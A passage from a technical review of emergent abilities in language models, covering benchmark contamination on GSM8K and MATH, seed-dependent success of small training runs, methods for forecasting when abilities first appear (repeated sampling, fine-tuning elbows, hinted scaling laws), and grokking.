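None of this rules out ordinary leakage, and GSM1k, the set of new problems matched to GSM8K, gives an idea of how large it is. Human annotators wrote its 1,205 problems without help from language models. People solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes, so the new set doesn't seem harder for them. *Excess Separability* (2026) cautions that the two sets could still differ in some way that nobody matched, which would also produce a gap in models' scores.

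The largest drop on GSM1k was about 8 points, well below the newer models' average lead of 19 points at equal compute. The two studies cover different models, but memorised questions are unlikely to explain most of that lead. Even models that did worse on the new problems could solve many of them, and Phi-2 solved more than half despite a 6-point drop. However, the test can't measure the effect of practice on similar problems, because such practice would help on both the old and new problems.

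*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* also found that models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops in accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops gave the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models gave them a high probability and had almost no drop, although their training text contained a few GSM8K examples. The researchers concluded that leakage was only part of the explanation, and that developers may also have collected training data resembling the benchmark or picked the version of a model that scored best on it.

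Leakage can also be hard to detect until after further training. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small models on 25 billion tokens, with five copies of the GSM8K test set among the first 2 billion. Accuracy jumped when the models saw the test questions, but their advantage over models that had not seen them almost disappeared by the end. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on GSM8K's separate training problems restored an advantage of mostly 2 to 4 points. Some of this advantage carried over to altered versions of GSM8K problems after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, but none did after fine-tuning.

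These differences are small for a test of 1,319 problems. Kocyigit and Yildirim's method for calculating error bars gives an uncertainty of about 3 to 4 points either way in the difference between two models, not counting variation between training runs. The advantage recurs across several models, which is more convincing than any single result.

Heavier leakage, however, can sharply raise accuracy through memorisation alone. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Accuracy stayed near the minimum with 10 copies or fewer and jumped to near the maximum at around 100. But when they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell back to the level of models that had never seen the test set. Later fine-tuning on MATH's training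 problems lowered test loss for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies and raised it for those that had seen more, apparently because the latter forgot the solutions they had memorised. Only new or altered problems can distinguish memorisation from a gain in mathematical ability.

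## The view that chance decides which training runs succeed

Almost every curve in this debate plots one trained model per size, so it does not show how much of a jump is due to luck. Zhao and colleagues argue that near a threshold, otherwise identical training runs can succeed or fail by chance. In a 2025 paper, revised in February 2026, they trained small networks hundreds of times and changed only the random seed, which sets a run's initial weights and the order of its training data. Some networks learned the task and others failed, and larger networks succeeded more often. On this view, scale changes the odds of learning a skill, and a jump between two models may only mean that the smaller one was unlucky.

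### Addition with 200 seeds per size

The networks trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. Two changes of format made this easier. The networks wrote the answer backwards, starting with the units, so each new digit depended only on two digits and a carry from the step before. A marker in front of each digit also identified its column. In this format, 42 + 39 = 81 might become a4b2 + a3b9 = b1a8, where a marks the tens and b the units. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) found in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* that networks without these markers often add digits from neighbouring columns.

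Zhao and colleagues varied width and depth separately, measuring width by the number of attention heads per layer. One series of networks had 6 layers and between 1 and 12 heads per layer. The other had 8 heads per layer and between 1 and 12 layers. They trained 200 networks at each size and scored them by exact match.

No network of the smallest size could add 40-digit numbers. At many larger sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one low and one high. Zhao and colleagues counted any run above 20% as a success. As the networks grew, the share of successes and the average score of the successful runs both rose gradually, apart from one abrupt step between 2 and 3 layers. The mean over all runs also rose fairly smoothly, but the most common score stayed low while most runs failed, then jumped to the high cluster once most runs succeeded.

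Zhao, Saphra and Kakade (2024) reported in an early version of this work, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, that depth changed the odds of success while width improved the runs that succeeded. In the later results, however, both the odds of success and the performance of successful runs rose in both the depth and width series.

### What one run per size can show

An invented example makes the effect easier to see. Suppose that researchers train ten networks at each of three sizes and get these results:

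| Size | Failed runs | Successful runs | Most common score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 8, all at 0% | 2, all at 50% | 0% | 10% |
| Medium | 6, all at 0% | 4, all at 60% | 0% | 24% |
| Large | 4, all at 0% | 6, all at 70% | 70% | 42% |

Each increase in size adds two successes, yet the most common score goes from 0% to 0% to 70%.

A team that trains only one network per size gets one random draw from each row. Its most likely result is 0%, 0%, 70%, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 29%, and looks like a clear case of emergence. The team has a 19% chance of getting 0%, 60%, 70% and placing the threshold one size earlier, and a 5% chance of getting 50%, 60%, 70% and reporting smooth improvement. There is also a 28% chance that the score drops somewhere as the networks grow, and a 19% chance that all three fail.

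Zhao and colleagues found both kinds of curve in a second task, where networks had to count from one number to another. They trained 250 networks at each size and rated the curves with two indices from BIG-Bench. Both divide the total rise in score by the typical step between neighbouring sizes. "Linearity" uses the root mean square of the steps, and "breakthroughness" uses the root median square, which is unaffected by one huge step among many small ones. A curve of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 gets 4 on both indices, while 0, 1, 2, 3, 80 gets about 2 for linearity and 80 for breakthroughness.

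With the same data and settings, the seed with the highest linearity gave a nearly straight curve and the seed with the highest breakthroughness gave an abrupt one. These are the extremes of a large set, so they show the range of possible curves but not the typical one. Zhao and colleagues also point out that sharing a seed number does not meaningfully connect networks of different sizes. Each of their curves is therefore a series of separate draws, as in the table.

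### A split that remains without a pass mark

Exact match might have created the two clusters by exaggerating small differences. To check this, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous error score. For each test sum, they took the largest loss on any single token of the right answer, then averaged over all the sums:

error = average over sums of max over i of [−ln p(token i, given the correct tokens before it)]

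If a network gives one digit a probability of 10% and all the others 99.9%, the error for that sum is −ln 0.1, or 2.3. Raising the weak digit to 20% lowers the error to 1.6, and raising it to 50% lowers it to 0.7. Small changes in probability cannot make this error jump. Zhao and colleagues used the worst token's error rather than the average because mistakes are rare, and one bad digit among 40 would barely move an average.

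The clusters stayed apart under this measure, though they should have merged into one if they came only from the scoring rule. They also stayed apart when Zhao and colleagues used the lowest probability of any correct token, which doesn't stretch small probabilities as a logarithm does. The result was weaker for the counting task, where the failed runs were more spread out. For addition, then, the successful and failed networks had learned different things, and the scoring rule can't explain the whole split.

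Both measures are still strict, because one wrong digit makes the whole sum count as wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested networks on 100-digit sums and found that, excluding two runs that got almost nothing right, over 90% of the errors were single-digit mistakes. Such answers would be nearly perfect by token edit distance, so a score that averages over digits might show a much smaller gap between success and failure.

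### The smallest network that can learn the task

The odds of success rose gradually with network size, but highly successful runs first appeared quite suddenly, at 3 layers in one series and at 2 heads in the other. For each size, Zhao and colleagues measured how far the whole set of scores would have to move to match the scores of the largest networks, and this distance dropped sharply at the same two points. They take these sizes to be the minimum capacity the task requires.

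This preserves part of the threshold view, since a network can be too small to learn a task. But the most common score jumped only at larger sizes, so a researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate the minimum. The exact minimum depth is also uncertain, because an appendix to the paper lists 2-layer networks among those whose addition scores split most clearly, which would put the minimum one layer lower. The counting task gives a firmer example. One-layer networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers were nearly perfect at that length, but all of them failed at 60, regardless of width.

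A minimum of this kind applies only to a particular task and way of training. In *MicroAdder*, Zarechnev and Claude (2026) trained a network with one layer, one head and 57 parameters that got all 10,010 sums right in a test of 10-digit addition. It was trained on numbers of that length, so it didn't have to extend its method to longer ones. They entered it in Dimitris Papailiopoulos's contest to find the smallest network that can do this task. AI coding agents produced the first two entries, which had 6,080 and 1,644 parameters. People who set the weights by hand have needed only 36 to 40 parameters. A network can therefore be large enough to hold a solution that training rarely or never finds.

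Better training data can raise the success rate without any change in model size. In an earlier version of *MicroAdder* with 75 parameters, only about one seed in ten learned to add. Zarechnev and Claude then made sums with long carries much more common early in training and phased them out on a fixed schedule. With 74 parameters, all three seeds they tried succeeded. If the true success rate were still 10%, this would happen once in a thousand attempts, so the improvement is almost certainly real. Three successes don't show that every seed now works, because a method that succeeds half the time would also succeed on all three seeds one time in eight.

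### Retraining part of Qwen2.5

Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper substitute. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters, and replaced its final attention layer and output layer with random weights. They then trained the whole model on mixtures of news text and MMLU exam questions, using 80 different random replacements for each mixture.

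When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the models scored close to 0%. Guessing would give 25%, so they weren't producing a valid option. At a 10% share, the models split into a cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. At shares above 20%, all 80 models scored around 25% or higher.

The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the MMLU questions. Zhao and colleagues confirmed it (p < 0.001) with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. The loss on ordinary training text had only one peak across the same kind of runs, so the split didn't come from some models being better in general.

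This experiment tests multiple choice, not arithmetic, and much of it tests only whether models answer in the right format, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had already found to be a large part of MMLU's threshold. Replacing the last layer is also a poor imitation of pretraining, because all 80 models shared the lower layers of one successful run and therefore any luck in how those layers formed.

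The difference between model sizes may also come partly from extra training. With 10% MMLU data, every run of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached at least roughly the level of guessing, whereas the smaller model's runs had split. But Zhao and colleagues trained the larger model for five passes through the data and the smaller one for only two.

### Why longer sums leave room for luck

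Short training sums don't determine how a network should treat longer ones. Many procedures give the same answers up to 35 digits and different answers at 40, so the training loss can't distinguish between them. Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks on sums of up to 40 digits, with the same data in the same order. All ten reached a training loss close to zero and had perfect accuracy at the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely. The best run scored above 98%. In a further set of 15 runs, changing only the order of the data also made a large difference.

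These results are a problem for the view that loss determines ability. Du and colleagues found that loss predicts scores well across models of different sizes, but training loss did not predict which of Zhou and colleagues' ten runs would succeed.

In a similar grammar experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions. The training examples fit both the correct English rule and a simpler rule of moving the first auxiliary verb to the front. On sentences where the two rules give different answers, most 6-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each had learned to follow one rule. The 3-layer networks clustered around 70% and followed neither rule consistently.

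Arithmetic benchmarks for large language models are rarely like this. GPT-3's three-digit sums used numbers no longer than those in its training text, and GSM8K problems resemble many that models have trained on. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, excludes length generalisation from architecture comparisons because seeds and training order affect it so much. Runs do split between success and failure on some other tasks, though. In *MicroAdder*, results depended on the seed at a length the model had trained on. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), networks learning to tell whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones either succeeded or failed completely early on.

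### Ordinary pretraining with several seeds

Direct evidence from language models is scarce because repeating a large training run is expensive. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls varying the seed too expensive at large scale and instead estimates noise from the last checkpoints of a single run. *ReScraper* (2026) uses five seeds only for its smallest model, which has 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice.

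The closest match to Zhao and colleagues' result comes from Pythia, which has ten complete training runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave these models a string, repeated all but its last token, and checked whether they predicted that token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs succeeded at both 160 and 410 million parameters. Even at 410 million, only seven of the ten could complete every string in a larger set. The skill is far simpler than addition, but these are real pretraining runs with no replaced layers.

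Baherwani and colleagues also suggest why larger models succeed more often. To repeat a string, a model's attention heads must learn to attend to the right positions, and each head may learn this independently. If each had a 10% chance of learning it, a model with 4 heads would succeed 34% of the time and one with 16 heads 81% of the time. Real heads are unlikely to be this independent, but adding heads consistently helped in their experiments on artificial tasks. Larger models also learned earlier on average, so some failed runs might have succeeded with more training.

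The same Pythia runs look much more alike on ordinary benchmarks. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) found consistent accuracy across seeds at each size, with only two outliers among the 50 runs, but models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers. Averaging over many questions can hide these differences. If a model's success on each of 1,000 questions depended on a separate coin toss, its score would typically vary by only about 1.6 percentage points. Adding long numbers depends on one procedure, so differences in whether runs learn it don't average out.

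In the most relevant test on word problems, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models on 210 billion tokens, changing only the initial weights. The models solved an average of 4.1% of GSM8K, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, about what luck on individual questions would produce. The runs did not split into successes and failures, but these models may have been too weak to show such a split. By the 6ND rule, each used about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs in training, less than half of the GSM8K threshold that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated for models of that period. Nobody has published a similar set of runs just above that threshold.

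Chance may also matter less as models grow. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models trained from different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Complete failures still happen in small experiments. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight runs that differed only in their seed ended up clearly worse at predicting ordinary text than the other five.

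For arithmetic in large models, the remaining evidence is indirect. Llama 3 8B and two models of similar size from other developers all got nearly every simple sum right, which would be surprising if success at that size still depended on luck. However, developers might not release an unlucky model. Luck is more likely to show in the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, because accuracy was rising fastest around that size. But it got just over half of its two-digit additions right, a result between clear failure and clear success.

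## Can the onset be predicted from smaller models?

The competing views have different implications for predicting a larger model's abilities from small ones. If an ability is simply missing below the threshold, small models can't show when it will appear. If exact-match scoring hides steady progress, a finer measurement should reveal a trend that researchers can extend to predict the larger model's score. If practice lowers the threshold, it should also help researchers locate that threshold. And if chance determines which models near the threshold succeed, a forecast based on one model per size will often be wrong.

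OpenAI published the best-known early forecast in its 2023 report on GPT-4. It fitted a power law to smaller models' results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems graded by running tests, and extended the curve to GPT-4. OpenAI forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with 1,000 times less compute, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). Some individual problems did not follow the smooth average. The smaller models also already had some of the ability being forecast. Predicting when a model will first rise above chance is harder, because smaller models all score close to zero on the usual metrics.

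### Sampling until an answer passes

Asking a model each question many thousands of times can reveal success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, built a scoring method called PassUntil on this idea. They wanted to test OpenAI's claim openly, since OpenAI had not disclosed its method. (They put the compute gap in OpenAI's forecasts at more than 10,000 times.) For each problem, the model keeps writing answers until r of them have passed, where r is 1 or 2. If this takes K answers, the score is

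PU = r / K.

With a limit of about 100,000 answers per problem, the method could detect success rates of around 10⁻⁵. It works only on tasks where guessing scores zero, so it suits arithmetic but not multiple choice.

When r is small, the score is too high on average, even though it is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the true success rate. With r = 1 and a true rate of one in 1,000, the average of 1/K is about seven in 1,000, because lucky early passes raise the average so much. With r = 2, the average score is about two in 1,000. When r = 1, the score exaggerates the success rates of the weakest models most, which makes progress look slower than it is.

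To extend the scores to larger models, Hu and colleagues used the same formula as the scoring-rule view, in which a power law for the loss gives

PU ≈ exp(−c × N^(−α)),

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. Taking logarithms twice turns this into a straight line:

log(−log PU) = log c − α × log N.

They trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. They fitted the line to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the largest one. One version of the forecast used the average score on the whole test. The other fitted each problem separately, and for problems that were too hard to give usable scores, it used the model's loss on the reference answer. These are the results for the 2.4-billion-parameter models:

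| Task | Actual score | Forecast from test average | Forecast from separate problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

In Date Understanding, the model works out a date from a short description. In Emoji Movie, it names a film from a string of emojis, a task that other researchers have cited as an example of emergence.

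The forecast at the top right is the paper's headline result, with an error of 0.05%. The other seven forecasts miss by between 2% and 21% of the actual score. An error as small as 0.05% must be partly luck, since the score on each problem is based on only one or two passes. Fitting the problems separately also made the Emoji Movie forecast worse.

Even so, these are forecasts of real pass rates from a smooth measure, and Wei had said he had not seen any. Two of the tasks have scores so low that an ordinary test would probably have shown zero. However, the forecasts extended to only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Each model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and (2.4 / 1.5)² ≈ 2.6.

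### When the line bends

Hu and colleagues also tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples. On five of them, the results curved away from the straight line, with α increasing as the models grew, which they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge the shape of the curve. Each task had only 20 test questions.

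GPT-3's addition scores bend in the same way. A straight line through the three-digit scores at 125 million and 6.7 billion parameters predicts 2.7% for the 175-billion-parameter model, which scored 80.4%. Measuring the small models more finely would not have corrected that prediction, because the trend changed.

A common explanation for sudden improvement is that a task takes several steps, all of which have to go right. Hu and colleagues proved that this has the opposite effect if each step's success rate follows its own power law. The negative logarithm of the score is then a sum:

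−log PU = c₁ × N^(−α₁) + c₂ × N^(−α₂) + …

As model size N grows, the terms that shrink fastest become negligible and only the slowest one remains. Easy steps speed up progress at first, but the hardest step later limits it, so α falls with N.

Their alternative is that a model contains several mechanisms, or circuits, that can each solve the problem, and that it passes if any one of them works. The best circuit sets the score:

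−log PU = min(c₁ × N^(−α₁), c₂ × N^(−α₂), …)

A circuit that performs poorly in small models but improves quickly will eventually overtake one that started better, and α rises when it does. For addition, the circuit that starts better might estimate the size of the answer, while the one that overtakes it works out the digits and carries. That would fit the signs that GPT-3's smaller models were mostly estimating.

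The evidence for this is weak. A curve that assumes two circuits fitted the five tasks better than a straight line, but it has twice as many adjustable constants, so a better fit was likely anyway. Hu and colleagues call their check superficial, and they did not look for the circuits inside the models or forecast results on any of the tasks whose curves bend. If they are right, the prospects for forecasting are poor, because all the data from small models may describe a circuit that matters little in larger ones.

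### Moving the threshold with fine-tuning

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that training on a task lets weaker models rise above chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues used this effect for forecasting. They fine-tuned small models on different amounts of task data, measured how the threshold for beating chance moved, and extrapolated to where it would lie with almost no task data.

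They used pretraining loss as the measure of scale and described performance with a line that is flat and then rises:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score below the threshold, and A is the slope above it. E is the loss at which the line turns upwards, which they call the elbow. More fine-tuning data moves the elbow to a higher loss, meaning a weaker model, and they fitted the movement with

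E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C,

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants. Setting D to the number of solved examples in a few-shot prompt gives the forecast for a model without fine-tuning.

The models came from OpenLLaMA, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. Snell and colleagues fitted the formula only to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, then compared the forecast with the elbow they found when they included the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The most useful data came from the smallest fine-tuning sets that still produced an elbow, often a few hundred examples. They tested GSM8K, MMLU, a common-sense quiz called CommonsenseQA, and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the observed elbow. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.)

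An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. In the earlier example based on Du and colleagues' formula, lowering the loss threshold by 0.1 multiplied the number of parameters needed by 2 to 16, depending on the exponent. The method's range is clearer when measured in compute. Snell and colleagues removed the best checkpoints from the fit step by step and looked for the earliest forecast still within 0.1 nats. The first model past the threshold had used 4.3 times as much compute as the best model in that fit on MMLU, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

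On GSM8K, the lead was 3.9 times, but the result is less clean than on MMLU. Once the larger models were included, three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were slightly past the elbow. Nobody looking at the small models alone would have noticed, because those checkpoints scored below 3%, and always giving the most common answer in the training set would score 2.6%. The forecast also worked without those three. In addition, one forecast failed between two that succeeded, and the 3.9 figure is measured from the earlier success. The forecast failed narrowly, but this shows that the outcome near this limit depends partly on noise.

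The method forecasts when scores will start to rise, but not how good the model will eventually be. It can still help with decisions about training. For example, again using only small models, it correctly forecast that the second version of OpenLLaMA, which was trained on different text, would pass the MMLU threshold earlier than the first.

Snell and colleagues also tried a much harder programming benchmark called APPS, on which even the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of problems. They forecast that a Llama 2 model would start to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. The forecast can't be checked because no Llama 2 model is that large.

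These results support the view that fine-tuning and scale can partly substitute for each other, and that the trade-off is regular enough to extrapolate. They don't show whether fine-tuning teaches the skill or brings out one the model already has, and Snell and colleagues say they do not know.

### Pass rates on GSM8K

In their work on scaling laws for generative evaluations, Schaeffer and colleagues applied repeated sampling directly to word problems. They tested eight Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters at several points in training, covering about five orders of magnitude of compute. Because sampling takes a lot of compute, they used 128 randomly chosen GSM8K problems.

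Their measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is right. The obvious way to estimate it is to find the share of right answers, p, and calculate 1 − (1 − p)^k, but this is biased when there are few samples. They used a standard estimator that avoids the bias. For each problem, the model writes n answers, of which s are right, and

pass@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If 2 answers out of 10 are right, for example, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of them contain no right answer. Pass@3 is then 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

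They fitted this law, in which C is now pretraining compute:

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ × C^(−α)

All three constants depend on k. With one attempt per problem, α was 0.121, so ten times the compute reduced the gap between −log(pass@k) and E₀ by about a quarter. With 10,000 attempts, α was 0.375 and the same increase reduced the gap by more than half. E₀ fell from about 2 with one attempt to close to zero with 100 and zero with 10,000. Allowing more attempts therefore makes the effect of compute much easier to see in weak models.

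Schaeffer and colleagues tested the law's forecasts by fitting it to checkpoints trained with less compute and predicting the performance of the fully trained 12-billion-parameter model. With 1 or 100 attempts, the forecast was reliable only if the fit included checkpoints within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute; with 10,000 attempts, the limit was about one and a half orders of magnitude. Even then, the error for 1 and 100 attempts levelled off at about 10% of −log(pass@k). For a model that solves 2% of problems at the first attempt, an error of that size means a forecast of either 1.4% or 3.0%.

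The fitted constants suggest that the curve is unreliable if extended much further. With E₀ at 2, no amount of compute could raise pass@1 above exp(−2), or 14%. A second version of the law, which treats parameters and training tokens separately, fits the same checkpoints more closely and has an E₀ of 3.87, which would cap pass@1 at 2%. Models trained on other text passed both limits years ago, so results from weak models are evidently of little use for predicting where the curve will level off.

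A third law replaces compute with the probability the model assigns to the worked solutions supplied with GSM8K. Even a model that never solves a problem assigns its solution some probability, which rises as the model improves. The law's constants barely changed when Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it to checkpoints with 100,000 times less compute than the target. That range is much longer than for the other two laws, but the forecasts were about as accurate, slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k. To use this law before training a larger model, a researcher would also have to forecast the probability the larger model will assign to the solutions. On the harder MATH benchmark, the exponent was stable over only two orders of magnitude of compute.

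These results come from one family of models that never got good at word problems. With only 128 problems, each counts for 0.8% of the score, so a few easy ones could dominate pass@1. The steady improvement in pass@10,000 may also partly reflect better guessing, because most GSM8K answers are modest whole numbers and a model with 10,000 attempts will sometimes reach the right one through bad reasoning.

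Krajewski and colleagues fitted a similar law without E₀ to single-attempt accuracy on 12 benchmarks. They used models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs to forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, but on GSM8K it was 5.6, the largest of the 12. They excluded every model that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy, so their method works on GSM8K only once accuracy has begun to rise. A tenth of their training text came from a mathematics dataset, which probably made accuracy there rise early.

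### Giving small models part of the solution

The longest and newest successful forecast for GSM8K comes from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, November 2026), which added hints to the problems so that even weak models could solve some of them. The first kind of hint shows the model the beginning of a worked solution, and the second shows the whole solution with some words hidden. In the third, a stronger model with the solution in its prompt helps choose each token, and the hint level H sets how much weight that model's choices get.

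Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help had much the same effect as extra compute. Van Adrichem and colleagues combined the two in one formula:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) × σ(aC + bH + c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here C is the logarithm of pretraining compute, H is the hint level, F is the floor score for weak models, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The ratio b/a is the increase in C that has the same effect as a one-unit increase in H. Once the formula is fitted to small models at every hint level, setting H to zero gives a forecast of a larger model's unaided score.

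They tested this on Delphi, a series of open models that share a training recipe and range from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs. Every model below 10²² FLOPs solved between 0.5% and 2% of the GSM8K problems, while the largest solved 25.9%, so this looks like a typical case of emergence. They forecast the largest model's accuracy to within 3 points using the third kind of hint and only models with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's compute. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a forecast that was 13 points too low, and adding models up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points.

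This is strong evidence that models below a threshold contain some information about what happens above it. Their accuracy with help was of some use for forecasting, although their unaided accuracy was useless, as Wei and colleagues would expect.

The result also supports the view that random variation between training runs affects forecasts. Delphi originally had one training run at most compute budgets. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained more, so that every budget below the largest had three runs with different seeds, and averaged the results. They repeated the forecast with nine different sets of small models, and the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points when they used only the original run at each budget. Most of the earlier forecasts relied on one run per size.

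The other two kinds of hint were less reliable on Delphi. Beyond a tenfold gap in compute, one gave forecasts much too low and the other much too high, although averaging the two worked well. Many of the models were too weak to use the hints, and those trained with less than 10²² FLOPs solved at most 12% of the problems even when given the whole solution except the answer. The more successful method needs a strong model with the same tokeniser, which doesn't always exist.

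On harder benchmarks, van Adrichem and colleagues averaged the two simpler kinds of hint to forecast the scores of the largest models in the Qwen and Gemma families. For example, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted a score of nearly 100% on AIME, an American mathematics competition, for a model that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks they report, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3 and worked better than pass@k in the same kind of formula.

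All of these GSM8K forecasts are backtests, in which the researchers held back the results of models that already existed. This makes it easier to choose a formula that happens to fit the target. Delphi is the only series in the hint study built for this purpose, and its largest model is a single run, so nobody knows how far from 25.9% a run with another seed would have scored. A forecast published before the larger model had finished training would be a better test.

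### How far other 2026 methods reach

Sampling thousands of answers takes a lot of compute, so several groups have looked for signals that need less. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ran models over expert solutions and recorded measures at each token, such as how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how uncertain its prediction was. They combined ten measures with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 possible signals, all from a single pass over the solutions.

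Patel and colleagues used these signals to forecast the final accuracy of OLMo-3-7B from checkpoints early in its training, across an 18-fold gap in compute. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. But the signals gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks, all ten were multiple choice, and all the results came from one training run. On harder reasoning tests, including competition mathematics, the signals followed smooth curves during pretraining. The researchers did not test whether these curves could predict accuracy on those tests.

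Another approach is to train a neural network to extrapolate. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports an average error of 1.99% across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped curve. An average over so many tasks is weak evidence of how well the method predicts those where accuracy stays flat and then climbs.

Researchers can at least use very small models to forecast loss. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and found that they followed a scaling law, but only after a thorough search for good hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate). No law was visible when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, but with 256 combinations the law was accurate up to 268 million parameters.

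Extrapolating much further was unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to separate samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave widely different values for the loss that no amount of training could remove. This is a problem for forecasting a large model's loss and then using a loss threshold to predict its arithmetic ability, since small errors in loss can mean large errors in model size. Forecasting scores is harder still, and Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

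Forecasts based on compute also go out of date, especially in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues found that the best math scores at a given level of compute keep rising. They estimate that a model pretrained with 10²⁴ FLOPs would score 54% on the hardest MATH problems after further training, but if this trend continues, newer training methods will make that estimate too low.

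## Do skills appear suddenly within one training run?

In most of the jumps described so far, a model of one size fails at a task and a larger model succeeds. A skill can also appear suddenly within a single run, when a model fails a task at one training step and succeeds soon after. Either kind of jump can happen without the other.

A skill can appear suddenly within a training run without causing a jump in final scores between model sizes, and such a jump can occur without sudden learning. Suppose three networks of increasing size each learn a skill abruptly, going from 0% to 100% after 100,000, 50,000 and 25,000 steps respectively. If training stops at 60,000 steps, they score 0%, 100% and 100%, which looks like a threshold in size. If it continues to 200,000 steps, all three score 100% and the threshold disappears. Now suppose a small network can never learn the skill, while a larger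 one gains one percentage point every 1,000 steps until it reaches 100%. The final scores jump between sizes, although neither run had a sudden change.

The loss view links longer training and larger models because both reduce pretraining loss. Du and colleagues found a single curve for their models, but this is not a general rule.

### Late success on a small table

The best-known sudden change within a run is grokking, in which test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy is near perfect. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in tables of modular arithmetic. In modular arithmetic, numbers start again from zero after a fixed limit, as on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. Most of their tables used 97 numbers, each represented by an arbitrary symbol instead of digits.

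In the paper's most dramatic example, the network learned division from half of the table. (In modular arithmetic, x / y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, so the answer is always one of the 97 symbols.) Within 1,000 steps, it got nearly all of the training half right. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved in the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

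All-or-nothing scoring of long answers can't explain this delay, because each answer is a single symbol. A continuous score would not have shown steady progress either, because the loss on the unseen half rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it started to fall.

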